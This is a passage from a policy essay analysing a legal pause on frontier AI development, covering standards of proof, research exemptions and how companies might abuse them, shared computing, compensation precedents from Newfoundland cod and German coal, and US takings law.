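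The two sides' mistakes can be compared directly. Let $p$ be the probability that a project is dangerous, $H$ the harm if the government permits a dangerous project and $F$ the loss if it forbids a harmless one. Forbidding the project has the lower expected cost if

$$pH > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If wrongly allowing the frontier company's training run would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly forbidding it, the government should forbid the run once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. The company would in effect have to prove its model safe. For a university experiment whose benefits are four times the harm it could do, the threshold is 80%, so the burden of proof would fall on the critics. The start-up would face nearly the same standard as the frontier company, and the hobbyist's standard would depend on the model he downloaded.

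A well-known problem with this approach is that if $H$ includes human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any frightening story would be enough to ban a project. But the losses from forbidding AI can be enormous too. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that humanity dies out or declines badly within 100 years without AI at over 50%. If that second risk were spread evenly, a year's delay would add about half a percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. According to the blog, however, the dangers of a world without AI would probably build up over generations, which makes the first years of a pause less risky and a permanent ban much riskier.

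A high standard of proof can also turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. Astral Codex Ten argues that regulators tend to err on the side of caution, preventing bad things but also many good ones, such as useful medicines that take too long to approve. Nobody yet knows what would prove a superintelligent system safe, so a developer that must supply such proof before the pause ends may wait forever unless the law specifies which tests it has to pass.

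Whatever the standard of proof, the frontier company should have to provide most of the evidence, because it has the model, the training records and the staff who understand both. A critic who had to prove the danger without these would nearly always lose, even if the model were dangerous. The university group could publish its code. The hobbyist may be unable to test his model, in which case the company that released the weights is the obvious one to ask.

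## Could exemptions, shared access or compensation spread the costs?

If a hobbyist can't afford to test his model, someone else can pay for the tests. A government could ease the other burdens of a pause by exempting some developers, lending researchers chips or giving them access to models, setting an end date, limiting what leading developers earn, or compensating people who lose because of the pause. But some of these remedies would weaken the pause, and few appear in the proposals that would stop any developers.

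### Exemptions and how people abuse them

Safety researchers perhaps have the clearest need for an exemption. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the Sanders–Casar pause. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, published in 2024, took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, nearly four times the bill's threshold. A doctoral student who briefly retrained it to study deception would probably break the law, and so might a company that fixed a security flaw by retraining a model it already sells. The MIRI draft treaty is more lenient on this point, with an exception for safety evaluations.

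An exemption for research gives people a reason to call other work research. The international moratorium on commercial whaling, in force since 1986, allows countries to license whaling for science, and Japan did so on a large scale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japanese whalers had killed about 3,600 minke whales under the programme, and the meat went on sale. The court noted only two peer-reviewed papers based on the results.

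An AI company could similarly call its next product a safety experiment to qualify for an exemption. Lawmakers could make this less attractive by exempting only models that nobody may sell or use to train other models. This rule would remove the company's main reason to cheat without taking anything away from the student. The company would still keep whatever its researchers had learned.

Exemptions for small developers encourage companies to stay small, or to look small. French employers used to face extra duties once they had 50 workers, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many firms stopped at 49. An AI company could go further by funding ten start-ups, having each train one part of a system, and combining the parts.

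The usual defence is to add up everything that one company controls. Sanders's data-centre bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), adds up connected sites that belong to a company and its affiliates. It covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or racks that draw a lot of power. A company could still stay under that threshold by building two 15-megawatt halls in different towns. The bill also covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which might include these halls, but it doesn't define the phrase.

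A stricter rule could treat a start-up as part of any company that had invested in it. That would stop most of the cheating, but it would also deny the exemption to many genuine start-ups, which often take money from the leading companies.

### Chips and models for outsiders

Shared computing power would mainly help academics, and it would not require exempting anyone from the limits on training. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024 with computing time from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. By the end of 2025, Congress had provided far less, and the foundation was looking for an organisation to run a longer-lasting version.

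A bill summary from the office of Sen. Blackburn (R-Tenn.) describes a permanent NAIRR that would also be open to students, non-profits and small businesses. Federal agencies and private companies would have to donate the resources. In a pause, some likely donors would be the companies the pause restricts, and they could stop donating if money ran short or researchers published something they disliked.

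Other governments have bought chips or subsidised their use. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 chips, in Bristol in 2025. The European machine JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000, and India subsidises the rental of some 38,000 for researchers and start-ups.

If 1,000 researchers shared Isambard-AI equally, each would get about five chips, which would more than double what a typical academic has. But a single group using the whole machine at 25% utilisation could reach the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about nine days and the Sanders–Casar threshold in about 12 weeks. Public computers would therefore need the same inspections as private ones.

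A pause could also delay new public computers and upgrades to existing ones. Sanders's data-centre bill forbids both upgrades and new construction, with no exemption for research. Frontier, a federal supercomputer in Tennessee that outside scientists can use, has liquid cooling and can draw more than 20 megawatts, so the bill would bar the government from upgrading it. The government could instead rent chips from paused companies, if they had any to spare. At $2 an hour each, 5,000 chips would cost about $88 million a year.

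More chips don't give researchers access to the best models, most of which are closed. Developers could let vetted outsiders study these models under supervision. The most basic access would only let researchers send questions to a fixed version of the model. The next level would let them retrain it or examine its internal calculations while the weights stayed on the company's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already lets researchers do this kind of work remotely, but on open-weight models.

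No company has promised access on that scale for research. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have a narrower job than open-ended academic research. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a possible model, since it gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, but extending it to frontier models is only a suggestion.

Supervised access could undermine a pause if people used the models to build better ones. When DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason in 2025, it used about 800,000 examples, most generated with its model R1. A quota of 20,000 answers per researcher would be enough for many studies, but 40 researchers who pooled their quotas would have 800,000. The company would have to monitor use for such pooling, so researchers would have to accept that a company they might criticise could see their questions.

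### Ending a pause

An expiry date for the moratorium costs the government almost nothing and helps everyone who has to plan around the pause. A start-up can work out whether its cash will last, and an electrician can decide whether to wait for the next data centre or move. But the danger may not have passed by then. Developers could also spend the pause preparing an enormous training run for the day it ends, so an expiry date works better with a limit on how fast training runs may grow afterwards.

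None of the main proposals for a legal pause has a fixed end date. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a milder bill that would not impose a pause, would end its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Companies that broke its rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A company that paid the minimum for all seven years would owe about $2.6 billion, which the largest developers could afford. A pause with an expiry date therefore needs penalties large enough that companies can't just pay them until it ends.

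Ending a pause when stated conditions are met fits its purpose better than ending it on a set date, if someone can tell when they are met. The Sanders–Casar requirement that the new department be fully staffed is a doubtful condition because large agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a strict reading could prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

Sanders's data-centre bill sets many more conditions. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that provide for federal approval of AI products, prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would need the consent of affected communities. They could not receive subsidies, raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would have to create union jobs. Even then, the moratorium would continue until a law expressly ended it.

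Some of these conditions would spread the gains from AI more widely, but only after the moratorium. An electrician who lost a contract in its first month would get no compensation, but might be able to compete for a better-paid contract years later. The list of conditions also prolongs the moratorium, because each one gives some legislators a reason to vote no.

The pause could also end once models pass safety tests. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that this is risky because tests for dangerous abilities can't detect failures nobody has thought of. They prefer a limit on computing power that an expert panel revises regularly. The panel could use broad tests of ability to see how much models can do with less computing. The limit could then change without a new law, but a project that a small developer began legally could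 be illegal a year later. A promise that approved projects may finish would protect the developer, but it would also let some runs above the new limit continue.

### What the leaders may earn and buy

A government could let the leading developers keep their models but tax the profit they make while challengers wait. In the earlier example, a pause turned a leader's yearly loss into a profit of $7 billion. A 50% tax on that profit would raise $3.5 billion, which could pay for shared computing or support for workers.

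The company could avoid the levy by spending the $7 billion on chips. American tax law lets businesses deduct most equipment in the year they buy it, so if the levy followed the same rules, the company would have no profit left to tax. It would then come out of the pause with far more computing power than its challengers. A limit on earnings would therefore strengthen the leading companies unless their purchases were limited too.

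Lawmakers could also forbid the leading companies from buying rivals during a pause. This would prevent some of the concentration that Bedoya fears, but a struggling start-up might lose its only buyer and close, and the leading companies could then hire its staff anyway. An exception for companies that would otherwise fail might help, as long as they first had to look for a buyer outside the top few.

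These limits are so far only suggestions. The closest provision in a bill is the wealth-sharing condition in Sanders's data-centre moratorium, which doesn't set a tax rate or list who would be paid.

### Paying those who lose: cod and coal

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador after the stock collapsed. About 30,000 people in the province lost their work. The fisheries minister first offered fishers C$225 a week for ten weeks. Some of them tried to break down the door of the room where he announced it. The government soon raised the payments to as much as C$406 a week, depending on past earnings.

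A second programme, with a budget of C$1.9 billion, followed in 1994. About 40,000 people qualified, far more than the government had expected. The government moved money from retraining to income support and still had to stop the payments in 1998, a year early. The budget, which also covered retraining and administration, came to less than C$50,000 per person over about four years.

The money went to fishers and fish-plant workers who could show they had depended on the fishery. Those with short or irregular work histories often failed to qualify, and the programmes did not cover shopkeepers and lorry drivers whose customers had stopped earning. Between 1991 and 2001 the province's population fell by about a tenth. The government had announced a two-year moratorium but did not lift it until 2024.

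Germany paid companies as well as people when it decided in 2020 to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. It promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion for closing their lignite (brown coal) plants and mines. Owners of hard-coal plants could bid for compensation in auctions, and those who asked for the least money per tonne of carbon dioxide saved generally won. The first auction closed 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for about €317 million. The maximum price fell over time, and owners who wait too long will get nothing.

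Most of the money, up to €40 billion, went to the mining regions to spend on things like railways, research institutes and new businesses. Only about 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so this was roughly €2 million per job. Workers aged 58 or over could also get an allowance until they retired, from a total budget of almost €5 billion. Younger workers did not qualify for the allowance, nor did miners in countries such as Colombia and Russia, which supplied much of Germany's hard coal.

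Germany may have paid the coal plant operators too much. Critics said that the rising price of carbon permits would have closed many of the plants anyway, and in 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning coal in 2030, eight years earlier than planned, for the same €2.6 billion. A government that compensates AI companies would also struggle to set the right amount, because it would have to guess what they would have earned from models they never built.

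Compensating AI companies would also take far more money. If investors require a 15% return, a one-year delay costs a company worth $1 trillion about $130 billion, roughly 30 times what Germany promised the two lignite operators. Helping workers would cost much less. Paying $1,000 a week for a year to 50,000 people who had been building data centres would cost $2.6 billion.

Compensation can encourage the activity that a government wants to stop. If companies expected to be paid for idle chips, they would keep buying chips until the pause began. Paying only for chips bought before lawmakers started to debate compensation would prevent most of this. An auction with a falling price, as in Germany, would reward companies that gave up their chips early, but they would offer their oldest chips first.

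The current American bills include none of these measures, as far as their published terms show. Sanders's data-centre bill contains no compensation, and the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill mentions none.

### Could AI companies demand payment in court?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Owners usually win these cases when officials physically take their property. In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for the share of their crop it required them to hand over. A developer forced to surrender its chips could cite that case.

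A developer that keeps its chips but is barred from training large models on them would have to argue that the rule itself amounts to a taking. Since the *Penn Central* decision of 1978, courts have normally weighed three things in these cases: how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

Owners have lost such cases even when their property stood to fall sharply in value. In 1915 the Court allowed Los Angeles to shut down a brickyard, although the owner said the land's value would fall 92.5%, from about $800,000 to $60,000. By the formula used earlier for investors' losses, a pause would have to last more than 18 years to cost a company that share of its value.

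The closest precedent for a pause is probably *Tahoe-Sierra*, from 2002. Officials had halted nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they prepared a plan. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, though it suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of one lasting more than a year. A short AI pause would therefore be fairly safe from takings claims. A pause that lasted longer because Congress refused to staff a department would be easier to challenge.

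The government also has a stronger defence against compensation claims when it stops something dangerous. In 1887 the Court refused to compensate a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value under the state's ban on alcohol. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further than closing a business, since its sponsors say the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could also forfeit intellectual property and assets tied to violations. Courts generally treat forfeiture as a penalty, so owners rarely have a right to compensation.

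Companies that warned of the danger themselves would have an even weaker case for compensation. The findings in Sanders's data-centre bill quote the heads of several leading developers, including Amodei, who said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. A government lawyer could argue that these companies can't have reasonably expected to keep building more powerful models without interruption. The same argument could apply to anyone who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November, since Amodei's essay had come out in September.

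The companies could reasonably respond that their leaders mostly supported a pause that others would join, not a ban in the United States alone. Warning about a product also doesn't mean giving up the right to own it. Drug makers list side effects, and people don't generally take that to mean they expect a ban. The warnings would probably weaken the companies' argument about what they expected, but they wouldn't settle the case.

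Suppliers that never warned anyone would have little better chance of compensation. When the US government requisitioned a steel company's output during the First World War, a customer lost a profitable contract, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the customer nothing. A builder or chip maker that lost an order because of a pause would face the same objection.

Employees would have even weaker grounds to sue, because the government doesn't take a worker's property by eliminating her job. Several employees have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill anyway. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. If he lost his job because of the bill, he could claim ordinary unemployment benefits, but anything more would be up to Congress.
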